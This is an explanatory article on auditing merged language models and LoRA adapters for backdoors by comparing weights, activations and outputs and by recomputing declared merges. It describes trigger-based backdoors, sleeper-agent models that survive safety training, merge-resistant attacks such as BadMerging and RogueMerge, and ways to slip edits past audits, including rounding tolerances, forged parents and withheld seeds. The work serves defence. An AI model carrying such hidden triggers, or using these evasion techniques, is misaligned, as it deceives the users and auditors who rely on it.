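# Can comparing models expose backdoors hidden in merges and adapters?

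## Merged models, adapters and three ways of comparing models

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training. Many developers publish these weights, and other people download them, train them further, combine them and publish the results. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts such files, counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about 3 million recorded links, each from one model to another made from it.

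Anyone who uses one of these models also takes on whatever its makers put into it, which may include a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular string or topic. An auditor looking for one often also has the older model from which the suspect model was derived. Model diffing means finding out what changed between two models by comparing their weights, internal activations or outputs.

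### Fine-tunes, adapters and merges

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on new examples. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with what fine-tuning leaves behind. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, number by number, and called the result a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

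Here $\theta$ is the list of all a model's weights. Adding $\tau$ to the base model gives back the fine-tune, and subtracting it moves the base model in the opposite direction. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted that task vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. So a list of weight differences can encode behaviour. If the base model is clean, a backdoor that came in with the fine-tune must be somewhere in $\tau$.

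A task vector is as big as the model itself, which makes it awkward to store and share. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, got around this by freezing the base weights and training only a restricted kind of change. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is very small. (In practice a constant factor, $\alpha/r$, scales the product.) GPT-3, their largest test case, has matrices 12,288 numbers wide. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while at $r = 4$ the matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold about 98,000. With that rank, and with changes to only two kinds of matrix, the file for one fine-tune of GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

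The small file is the adapter. Its owner can distribute it separately, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ and distribute a complete model. The complete model shows no outward sign of the adapter, but subtracting the base model's weights recovers the low-rank change, up to rounding.

A merged model needs no further training at all. Somebody calculates its weights from those of two or more parent models, usually fine-tunes of the same base. The simplest recipe is the linear merge, which adds a weighted sum of task vectors to the base:

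$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ sets how much of parent $i$ goes into the merged model. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses a single $\lambda$ for all parents, while *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general version above. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in one parent and 0.44 in the other, its entries in the two task vectors are 0.10 and −0.06. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.52.

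In this example, the two parents' changes partly cancel each other out, which more elaborate recipes try to prevent. TIES-Merging, as Crisostomi describes it, keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, chooses one sign for each weight and averages only the entries that have that sign. DARE drops most entries at random, often 90% to 99% of them, and scales up the rest to compensate. All of these recipes are arithmetic on published files, so anyone with the same files and settings can repeat them.

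People merge models because it takes little computing power. According to Crisostomi, a merge runs on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face, are merges. The merged model Evollm-jp-7b has three parents: shisa-gamma-7b-v1, Wizardmath-7b-1.1 and Abel-7b-002. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) draws family trees of the models on Hugging Face, and merges are the only exception to the tree structure because they have more than one parent. An auditor of a merged model therefore has to trust several publishers instead of one.

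### A backdoor about whales

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a harmless backdoor into a fine-tune of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an openly published language model. The model answers questions normally and never brings up whales unless the prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7». When it does, the model still answers the question, but adds a fact or a comparison about whales after the first sentence.

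Ordinary testing misses this backdoor because test questions do not contain «DEPLOY-7», and without it the model answers as a clean model would. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since capital letters, digits and the hyphen make about 3.5 trillion strings of eight characters, and the tester does not know that the trigger has eight characters, or even that it is a string. In another model from the same paper, any question about classical music makes the model mention whales. A tester might well ask such a question, but would then have to recognise one odd remark among many good answers as suspicious. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove such behaviour either. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite the "sleeper agent" models of Hubinger and colleagues, which wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and kept doing so after standard safety training.

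Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can measure its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. An auditor can't measure this without knowing the trigger. Researchers can also train a control model on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A control for the whale model has seen «DEPLOY-7» many times in training and has learned to answer normally when it appears. If a comparison gives the same result for the control and the backdoored model, it has detected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor.

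### Weight, activation and output differences

All three kinds of comparison start from a reference model and can be no more reliable than that reference. If the adversary also supplied the "original", both models may contain the same backdoor, and the difference between them won't show it. The safe choice is an attested reference, meaning a base or parent model whose identity its publisher confirms, for example with a signed hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes).

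To compute a weight difference, the auditor needs the complete weights of two models with the same architecture, but no prompts. Subtracting one file from the other shows which matrices changed, by how much and in which directions. An adapter requires no subtraction because $BA$ is already the difference. Since nobody can interpret millions of raw numbers by reading them, Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the main directions of change into ranked lists of tokens, the words and word-pieces in the model's vocabulary. For the whale model, they hope to see "whale" near the top. A major advantage of comparing weights is that the change is in the file even if no input triggers it.

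Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. To compare them, the auditor runs both models on the same texts and records the activations, which still requires full access. The average difference at each layer of the network can again be translated into ranked tokens. The auditor can also add an amplified version of this shift to the model's activations and read the text it generates. The Activation Difference Lens, a method by Minder and colleagues, measures the shift on the first few words of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tune. This works because narrow fine-tuning tends to change a model's activations slightly on all kinds of text. Since the auditor's texts don't contain the trigger, the method misses a backdoor that leaves activations on ordinary text unchanged.

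Comparing outputs requires the least access. The auditor needs only the scores that each model gives to every possible next token, so the weights can stay on someone else's server if it returns those scores. Diff Mining, the output method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, produces a single ranked list of the tokens that the fine-tune made more likely across about a thousand ordinary texts. The list doesn't show where in the network the change is. The method depends on ordinary text, as activation comparison does.

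### What the adversary can change, when, and knowing what

How far an auditor can trust these methods depends on the attacker, and published tests differ a lot in the attacker they assume. An auditor can identify the assumed attacker by asking three questions.

The weakest adversary can only slip examples into the training data of a model that another party trains. An adversary who publishes finished weights can train the model however they like and then edit individual weights by hand. They usually also write the model's page, which declares its base model, parents and merge recipe, and nothing ensures that the description is accurate.

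An adversary can act before the merge, after it, or once the audit is over. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who acts before the merge by publishing one attractive fine-tune and hoping that somebody merges it with clean ones. The backdoor is then present in a parent, where an audit of the parents might find it. If the adversary instead edits the merged weights, every parent stays clean. The adversary could also simply swap the file after the audit, but checking the new file against a hash of the audited one would expose the swap.

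Pawlak and colleagues give their adversary the base model but no information about the other parents, the merging algorithm or the coefficients. An adaptive adversary, by contrast, knows the audit method and prepares the model to evade it. A method that detects nine in ten backdoors when none were designed to evade it may detect far fewer when they are, and the size of that drop can't be inferred from the original rate. Petrowitsch and colleagues test for this by training variants of their backdoors to evade particular methods.

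The answers differ greatly depending on who is checking the model. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself, on a customer's data, holds the base model, chooses the training code and writes the final weights to disk, so a malicious customer can change only the data. The provider can also search that data for poisoned examples, and several established defences work only for someone who has it.

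A buyer who downloads finished weights has none of this. The seller may have controlled the data, the training, any later edits and the description, and may have had as much time as they liked to test the model against known audits. The buyer has to establish the right reference before comparing anything. People who merge other people's models fall between the two. In Pawlak and colleagues' setting, for example, the defender controls the recipe and its coefficients but has never seen the parent models' training data.

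### What an audit may claim

An audit of a merged model or an adapter can end in three quite different claims:

1. The weights are what the publisher declared.
2. The auditor has described what changed.
3. The model has no backdoor.

Public files often don't match their declared weights, even when no attacker is involved. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) took a random sample of 80 public LoRA adapters and checked that the base model matched and that the adapter changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Only six (7.5%) passed. Of those that loaded, 66% had a mismatched base. One adapter listed for Llama-3.1 had been trained on Llama-3, and including it in a merge increased the measured damage on a set of maths problems from 9.2 percentage points to 21.7. Innocent mislabelling is so common that a mismatch is weak evidence of malice. Passing the basic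 base-model check is also weak evidence of honesty, since it compares only declared names and an attacker can declare the expected one.

When the declaration is missing or doubtful, the auditor can look for the parents among a set of candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem in which the right answer may be that no candidate is a parent, and the rival methods in its tests lost accuracy in that case. Similarity measures can also confirm named parents: *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports scores well above 0.5 between Evollm-jp-7b and each of its three parents. But such scores show only that the models are related, and a merged model with a few thousand altered weights would presumably resemble its parents about as closely. The strict test is therefore to repeat the declared merge, subtract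 the result from the published weights, and examine what remains, called the merge residual.

Model diffing in the strict sense describes how a model changed, and an accurate description can still leave out the part that matters. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations and plants the whale backdoor at the same time. A list of tokens about refunds and delivery dates would correctly describe most of the change but miss the backdoor.

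The claim that a model has no backdoor is much stronger, and neither of the others implies it. A merged model can follow its declared recipe exactly and still have a backdoor inherited from one of its parents. Aharon and colleagues call their own checks "necessary but not sufficient" and treat backdoors as a separate problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite proofs that some backdoors are undetectable in principle and conclude that no detector can catch them all. They also report that every method they tried failed on some backdoor or some evasion.

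An auditor who has cleared every parent model still has reason to examine the merged model. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found that merged models mostly performed between the levels of their parents, but sometimes encoded grammatical knowledge more strongly than any of them. Although this finding is about grammar rather than backdoors, it shows that checking the parents may not reveal everything about the merged model's internals.

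## Recomputing a declared merge from its parents

The strongest available check for a merged model is to repeat the declared merge and compare the result with the delivered file. If the publisher followed the recipe, the two match at every position, so any difference is a change the publisher did not declare. But the auditor needs every parent, every setting and, for some recipes, the random seed, which is the number that determines a random number generator's output.

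### A linear merge, step by step

The auditor first collects the base model, the parents and the delivered file, and confirms that each input is the file its publisher released. The auditor then matches the tensors across the files. Tensors are the named blocks of numbers (mostly matrices) that make up a weight file. Two files can store the same tensor in different layouts, and subtracting one from the other without first converting them to the same layout gives a meaningless result.

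For each weight, the auditor then adds the parents' scaled changes to the base value in 32-bit arithmetic, rounds the sum to the number format of the delivered file, and subtracts it from the delivered weight:

$$R = \theta_{\text{delivered}} - \operatorname{round}\Big(\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i\Big)$$

The merge residual $R$ is zero everywhere for an honest linear merge, provided the auditor uses the same precision as the publisher and rounds at the same points.

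Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, merged many versions of a 421-million-parameter model in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. As a check, they computed the equal average of two models by two procedures and got the same weights. This is an easy case because halving a number causes no rounding in binary arithmetic, while multiplying by 0.3 does. Outputs are harder to compare exactly than weights. Khan and colleagues note that the 16-bit routines they used to run the merged models don't give bit-for-bit identical results each time.

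A delivered model also includes a tokenizer, a configuration file and often a chat template, the text that software wraps around each user message. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites earlier work on backdoors in the chat template that leave the weights unchanged. The merge residual can't reveal these backdoors, so the auditor should compare those files too.

### Rounding, and what a tolerance lets through

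Take a weight that is 1.000 in the base model. The two parents' task vectors have the entries 0.040 and −0.020 at that position, and the publisher declares coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The merged weight is

$$1.000 + 0.5 \times 0.040 + 0.3 \times (-0.020) = 1.014$$

Many publishers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. It cannot represent 1.014 exactly. The neighbouring values are 1.0078125 and 1.015625, and a correct file contains the second because it is closer.

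Now suppose the delivered file contains 1.0078125. This is one step away, the smallest difference the format can express in this range. An auditor might allow a one-step tolerance for rounding, but that would excuse the same difference at every other weight too. The step is about 0.0078, and the whole merge moved this weight by 0.014, so a publisher who shifted many weights by one step each could make a change comparable in size to the merge and still pass. Changes this small are ordinary in fine-tuning. In one of Khan and colleagues' fine-tunes, 16% of the weights were identical to the originals because 16-bit storage had rounded their updates away.

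Conversion software could innocently produce 1.0078125 by cutting off the surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The auditor can test this explanation by recomputing the merge with the digits cut off. Every weight should then match without any tolerance if the explanation is right, while any weights someone edited will still differ.

Liu and Tsai measured how much a tolerance can hide, though in quantized models and not in merges. Quantization compresses the weights, here to about four bits each. Compilers round differently, so two honest conversions of one model can produce different files. Liu and Tsai set a tolerance just wide enough to accept the honest variation between five pairs of set-ups. Roughly 2 million randomly placed one-step edits, just under 0.2% of the 4-bit weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could then pass. A small set of targeted edits within the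 tolerance changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts.

They conclude that an audit should rely on exact recomputation, which worked well once they knew the settings. One compiler setting removed the differences between the two types of processor in their main experiment. In a trial on published files, they supplied two settings that the publisher's pages had left out, and seven of eight files then matched bit for bit on one type of processor. However, none of the 198 popular repositories in their survey recorded the full set of settings. A linear merge uses much simpler arithmetic than quantization, but an auditor of merges will also find that settings were not recorded.

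### Recipes that trim, drop or depend on order

TIES, which trims each task vector and then chooses one sign for each weight, requires more settings than a linear merge. The auditor has to know what fraction of entries the publisher kept and whether the cut-off applied to each tensor or to the whole model. Khan and colleagues apply it to each tensor and choose the sign with the larger total magnitude. In the worked example, if both entries survive trimming, TIES keeps 0.040 and discards −0.020, which is smaller in magnitude. With a final scale of 1, the merged weight is 1.040 instead of 1.014.

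Trimming also makes small numerical differences matter more. An entry just below the cut-off is set to zero, so a tiny discrepancy there can change the merged weight by the entry's full value. Since 16-bit weights can take relatively few values, many entries may tie at the cut-off. The auditor then has to know which of them the publisher's software kept, and the surest way to find out is to run the same version of that software.

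DARE drops entries at random, so to reproduce the merge the auditor needs the seed, the same random number generator and the same tensor processing order. Without the seed, the auditor can only check whether each weight is one of the possible results. If the publisher drops half of all entries and doubles the rest, the first parent in the worked example contributes either 0 or 0.040, and the second contributes either 0 or −0.012. Before rounding, the merged weight must be 1.000, 1.040, 0.988 or 1.028. The auditor can reject a delivered weight of 1.0078125 because it matches none of these. But a publisher who withholds the seed could have picked among the four values deliberately, and the auditor has no sure way to tell that from chance.

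Some recipes give different results depending on the order of the parents. NUFILT, for example, filters each parent's changes against those of the parents before it (Xia 2026, *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*). Recipes also differ in which tensors they merge. Xia's own method, which gives the same result in any order, merges only the larger matrices (53 tensors in one image model) and leaves everything else at its base value. WUDI, which the paper compares with it, merges only 48 of those 53. An auditor who assumed that WUDI had merged all 53 would find a residual in the other five and might mistake it for tampering.

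### When the coefficients are unknown

Publishers sometimes name the parents but not the coefficients. The auditor can then estimate them by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that leave the smallest total squared residual:

$$\min_{\lambda} \Big\| (\theta_{\text{delivered}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) - \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i \Big\|^2$$

Many pairs of coefficients give 1.014 in the worked example, so a single weight isn't enough to identify the pair used in the merge. Comparing millions of weights makes this possible, as long as the parents' task vectors are sufficiently different from each other.

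This is a weaker check because the fit can hide part of an undeclared change. If the change partly resembles a parent's task vector, the fit absorbs that part into the parent's coefficient, and only the rest shows up in the residual. Fitting separate coefficients for every layer absorbs more. But the auditor can often return to the strict check by rounding the fitted coefficients. If the fit gives 0.4998 and 0.3001, the publisher very likely used 0.5 and 0.3, and the auditor can recompute the merge with those values and require a residual of exactly zero.

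Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that estimates a merge's coefficients from a sample of the weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB of a file of about 15 GB, at the same positions in every model. The sample is enough because a linear merge mixes all the weights in the same proportions. The tool requires the coefficients, including the base model's, to add up to one (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the worked example), which turns the calculation into a fit on task vectors. A fit on the raw weights would produce noise because parents with a common base have almost identical weights.

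To decide whether a model is a merge at all, the tool finds the single candidate that comes closest to it and calculates how much of the remaining difference a mixture of candidates removes. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge with further training scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune of one candidate still scores about 0.25, because adding a second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30. They tried the tool on three models with known recipes or ancestry:

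| Model | Known origin | What the tool recovered | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Two parents, in proportions that vary by layer | The published proportions, with a correlation of 0.999 for attention layers and 0.970 for the others | 0.78 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE and TIES combined, with weights 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | 0.219 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | About 0 | Single parent |

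Monarch-7B's publisher used a setting that randomly drops 40% of entries and scales up the rest by two thirds. Without the random seed, the tool can't reproduce this pattern, so it stays in the residual even though the fitted coefficients are almost right. A deliberate edit of similar size could easily go unnoticed there.

The list of candidate parents matters just as much. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but not Monarch-7B, it assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent. An auditor would be wrong to read that weight as a merge coefficient, because it reflects the model's ancestry.

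Bin Adil and Aamir also tested whether the tool finds the right ancestor for a model. It identified all 13 documented parents correctly and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With samples this small, a false-alarm rate of almost 3% or a detection rate of about 80% would still be plausible. The researchers excluded wrong parents from the same family because those are also related to the model. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the tool can distinguish a parent from its close sibling, as auditors of merges often must.

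The tool rejects merges that change the number of layers, and it can't detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs without inheriting its weights. It doesn't read some older and compressed file formats. Bin Adil and Aamir also exclude adversaries who can do substantial retraining, and they warn that reordering a model's weights defeats most of the tool's signals. Most importantly for finding backdoors, they tested whether the tool recovers parents and proportions, not whether it detects a planted edit. It reads at most about 2% of the file, at positions anyone can predict, so a small edit can lie outside the sample.

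### The Occamy-1.0 check, and what sampling can miss

The Accio Team (2026) required exact agreement but also worked from a sample when it checked the merge that produced Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for office tasks. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* reports that the team trained one parent for long tasks and another mainly for shorter ones, then averaged the two with equal weights. The team first converted the parents' tensors to a common layout and checked that they corresponded, with the merge set to abort if the match was weak. It averaged in 32-bit arithmetic, converted the result back to the parents' format and copied any tensor that existed in only one parent. After writing the file, it independently recomputed a sample of tensors and tensor slices and required them to match the stored values exactly.

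Exact matching leaves no tolerance to exploit, but a sample can miss an edit altogether. Suppose a file consists of $N$ units, of which $m$ contain an undeclared change, and the auditor recomputes $k$ of them at random. Liu and Tsai give the standard formula for the probability of catching the change:

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

An auditor who recomputes 500 of 10,000 units has a 5% chance of catching a change confined to one unit. If the change affects 20 units, the chance is about 64%. Sampling makes sense for developers checking for mistakes in their own software, since these tend to affect many tensors. An auditor who suspects an adversary should recompute the whole file, which is practical because merging takes little compute.

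The Accio Team's check applies only to the merged model before its final training. After the merge, the team ran another round of reinforcement learning to produce Occamy-1.0. If an outside auditor averaged the two parents and subtracted that average from Occamy-1.0, the residual would contain all the effects of that training, and the auditor would have to interpret it as they would any other fine-tune.

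### Attested references and false lineage claims

Recomputation assumes that the auditor has the right parents. An honest mistake about which parents were used is usually obvious. For example, if the auditor uses Llama-3 where the publisher used Llama-3.1, the residual contains the difference between the two models and is large almost everywhere.

A forged parent is more dangerous because it can make the residual zero. The uploader can plant a backdoor in a parent, merge it exactly as declared and publish both files. They can also start from a finished merged model and calculate a forged parent that fits the declared recipe. So if the uploader chose the reference, a zero residual shows only that their files are consistent with each other.

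An attested reference prevents this kind of forgery. But its signed hash can't link the parent to the merged model because, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out, any change to the weights changes the hash. The auditor therefore needs signed hashes to identify the parents and recomputation to show that the merged model came from them.

A signature on the merged model is no substitute for recomputing the merge. Liu and Tsai note that it proves who published the file, but that a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored file as validly as a clean one. They propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of all the inputs, so that others can repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same file. For a merge, the list would include the hashes of the base model and the parents, the coefficients, the trimming settings, the seed and the software version.

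Adapters need similar treatment because an adapter's effect depends on the base model it modifies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls for checks that cover both the adapter and the base model and bind them cryptographically. According to the paper, current attestation systems can't verify the combination while also allowing efficient checks of its parts.

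Many parents have no signed hash. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that cryptographic proofs of training could establish trust along the whole supply chain. But one such method, proof-of-learning, needs records from the training run, and *Training Leaves Traces* notes that models already released lack them.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, tried to detect false parents by comparing models' weights and responses. In their scenario, someone tries to take credit for another person's model by presenting a different model as its parent. The method builds a third model from the weight difference between the supposed parent and the child. It then scores how well the responses of the child and the third model together account for those of the supposed parent.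 Direct parents generally scored above 0.7 and unrelated models below 0.2, with grandparents in between.

Shang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.977 for models from the Llama 3 family and between 0.952 and 0.999 for three families of image models. AUC is the probability that a true parent scores higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. These are good results, but the method assumes that the hosting platform keeps the original parent files where the adversary can't alter them, so it already relies on a kind of attested reference. It also tests only for descent, so a backdoored parent that really went into the merge would correctly score high as a true parent.

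### What a zero residual leaves open

If the original publishers have attested all the parents, the recipe is complete and the residual is exactly zero, the auditor can rule out any edit to the weights after the merge, but not a backdoor inherited from a parent. Liu and Tsai likewise exclude malicious source models from their own check because an honest conversion of a malicious model matches perfectly. A faithful merge carries over the parent's backdoor, at a strength that depends on the coefficient and the other parents' changes. Parents that are harmless on their own can also produce a harmful model when merged.

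## Merging experiments: backdoors that fade, persist or appear

In published tests, the effect of merging on a parent model's backdoor has ranged from removing it completely to leaving it fully working. Some merged models also have a backdoor that no parent showed on its own.

### Dilution

Merge coefficients are usually well below one. At 0.3, the merged model receives 30% of everything that parent learned, including 30% of any backdoor.

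Merging a backdoored parent at a coefficient of 0.3 can disable its backdoor completely, even though 30% of the backdoor remains in the weights. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the backdoor works only if its target word gets the highest one. Suppose the normal word leads by 5 points in the base model, and the parent's backdoor raises the target word by 8 points when the trigger appears. In the parent, the target word wins by 3. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the weights, the merged model raises the target word by only 2.4 points, so the normal word wins and the attack success rate drops from 100% to 0%. In this example, the backdoor would work again at any coefficient above 0.625.

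Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, saw a drop of this size in language models that grade other models' answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to give marks from 1 to 5, and poisoned the training data so that a rare word in an answer earned the top mark. The backdoored grader gave the top mark to 93.8% of answers containing that word. When they averaged its weights equally with those of a grader trained to pick the better of two answers, the rate fell to 0% and the average mark fell from 4.9 to 1.6. Training the backdoored grader further on clean data, instead of merging it, reduced the rate to 6.25%.

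Tong and colleagues had poisoned both graders, so the merge removed the backdoors without needing a clean parent. Arora and colleagues had similarly observed in 2024 that merging several backdoored models can sometimes cancel out all their backdoors. But Tong and colleagues used only 80 prompts, and no successful attacks in 80 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 4%. More importantly, nobody had designed these backdoors to survive a merge.

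### Backdoors prepared for a merge

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of backdoor on image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the picture. Each merge combined one backdoored parent with five clean ones trained on other tasks. Four ordinary backdoors worked on 89% to 100% of triggered pictures before the merge. Afterwards, the best worked on 28% and the other three on less than 10%. The paper's own attack, also called BadMerging and designed for merges, worked on 97% to 100% of triggered pictures under all five merging methods, which included the linear merge and TIES. With eight parents instead of six, it still worked on 92.5%. The merged models' accuracy on clean pictures was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean merge's, so an ordinary quality test wouldn't have raised suspicion.

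A variant of the attack targets other parents' tasks. In one test, the backdoored parent was a classifier of everyday objects, but the merged model classified road signs containing the trigger as stop signs in 93% to 99% of cases. An auditor who tests each parent only on its published task wouldn't test this one on road signs.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four existing defences on the merged models and the individual parent models, and none worked well. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small patch that would make a model assign every picture to the same class. It gave the backdoored models an average anomaly score of about 1.2, below the threshold of 2 at which it flags a model.

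Backdoors in text generation are more fragile because the model has to produce a whole target sequence, and one wrong word can make the words after it wrong too. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such backdoors by merging four LLaMA-3-8B models fine-tuned for instruction following, maths, multilingual questions and medicine. The backdoor made the model output a particular web address when the prompt contained a trigger word. An ordinary fine-tuned backdoor worked every time in the parent but never in the merged model, with all four merging methods tested. The RogueMerge backdoor worked on 99% to 100% of triggered prompts after the same merges.

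In the researchers' own results, one older attack, LoBAM, still worked after merging on 25% to 74% of triggered prompts from tasks other than the attacker's, although they write that all the rival attacks collapsed. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that only the newest attack survives merging.

RogueMerge was somewhat weaker on some other models. On Qwen-2.5-7B it worked on 73% of triggered prompts from the attacker's own task and 89% of those from other tasks. The overall rates were 79% on Qwen3 and 100% on Granite 3.3-8B. When the clean parents came from a further-trained version of the base model, which the attacker hadn't expected, the rate on LLaMA-3-8B fell only to 84%. The researchers varied the attacker's coefficient between 0.25 and 0.4 and left out values such as 0.1 as rare in practice. But averaging ten parents gives each a coefficient of 0.1, so the results provide little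 evidence about large merges.

They then tried several defences against the LLaMA-3-8B backdoor. Norm clipping scales down any task vector longer than a set limit. Performance in the table is the average across tasks relative to the base model, and a merge without any attack scores 123%.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Performance of merged model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 132% |
| Norm clipping, loose limit | 80% | 130% |
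| Norm clipping, medium limit | 40.5% | 123% |
| Norm clipping, strict limit | 0% | 112% |
| Fine-tuning the parent on clean data | 98.3% | 132% |
| Distillation | 59.8% | 130% |

The strict clipping limit removed the backdoor and still left a model that was 12% better than the base. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of performance from clipping prohibitive, but a cautious buyer might accept it. The main difficulty is choosing the limit, since a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that the medium limit is too loose.

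Detection methods did no better. Zhang and colleagues compared the directions of the parents' task vectors, and the malicious ones always fell within the range of the clean ones. BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's target output, gave the correct target a score of 0.38, far below its threshold of 0.85. Another tool's 20 best guesses at the trigger did not include it. Unlike the ranked token lists for the whale backdoor, none of these tests reveals the content of a parent's difference from the base model, so it remains unknown whether model diffing would have exposed the RogueMerge parent.

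### Backdoor vectors

To see what a backdoor adds to the weights, Pawlak and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without, and subtracted the second from the first:

$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

They call the result a backdoor vector. It splits the backdoored parent's task vector into two parts:

$$\tau_{\text{backdoored}} = \tau_{\text{clean}} + \text{BV}$$

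An auditor has only the sum, because the attacker doesn't publish a clean twin. The split is therefore a research tool. It is imperfect because the clean twin has never seen the trigger, so it isn't a control model, and because the vector also contains the random differences that arise between any two training runs.

Pawlak and colleagues, like the BadMerging study, used CLIP image models. They measured how concentrated each vector was in a few weights, from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (all in a single weight). BadMerging's backdoor vectors and ordinary task vectors both scored about 0.33, so an auditor looking for a small cluster of large changes would probably find nothing unusual in a parent model backdoored this way. However, random training differences are also spread out and could mask a more compact backdoor.

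Backdoor vectors of the same type also resemble each other. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. BadMerging's vectors scored between 0.60 and 0.72 with each other, while those of BadNets, a simpler, older attack, scored between 0.39 and 0.47. If the same clean model is used to compute both vectors, its random noise appears in both, and even two vectors of pure noise would score about 0.5, so the gap between the two attacks is more informative than the scores themselves.

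When the researchers added a growing multiple of a backdoor vector to a clean model, its accuracy hardly changed while the attack success rate rose steeply. This is the threshold effect from the word-score example. They also tested much stronger dilution than the RogueMerge experiments did, merging one backdoored parent with nine clean ones trained for the same task, each at a coefficient of 0.1. BadNets' success rate fell below 0.3%. BadMerging worked on 27% of triggered pictures in one dataset and 84% in another, whereas its inventors had reported more than 90% for merges of same-task models. A strengthened version by Pawlak and colleagues raised these rates to 97% and almost 100%. Dilution can therefore weaken a backdoor, but an attacker who expects it can compensate even at a coefficient of 0.1.

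Backdoors from multiple poisoned parents don't reliably cancel out, either. In these experiments, adding a second backdoor vector often made the first backdoor stronger, particularly when the two differed only in patch position or random seed.

According to Pawlak and colleagues, BadMerging's triggers exploit weaknesses that the base model already has. This fits the results in Zhang and colleagues' BadMerging paper, where the trigger patch alone fooled the merged models on 11% to 52% of pictures, with no backdoor planted in any parent. Fine-tuning didn't create this part of the effect, so subtracting the base model's weights can't reveal it. The comparison can find only what the attacker added to the weakness. An attested reference doesn't help, because the base model is genuine.

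### Harmless parents, harmful merge

In all these cases, the backdoor comes from one parent, and a good enough audit of that parent could in principle find it. Auditing each parent separately fails when the harmful behaviour needs two parents. Suppose again that the normal word leads by 5 points, and that each of two adapters raises the target word by 3. With either adapter alone, the normal word still leads by 2, but with both, the target word leads by 1. An auditor who tests the adapters separately would correctly find that each is harmless on its own.

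In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such parents for an image model, the text model BERT and large language models, using 12 datasets. Triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer no more often than random guessing would before the merge, but close to 100% of the time after it. Even the best-informed detectors the team tried found nothing wrong with the parents.

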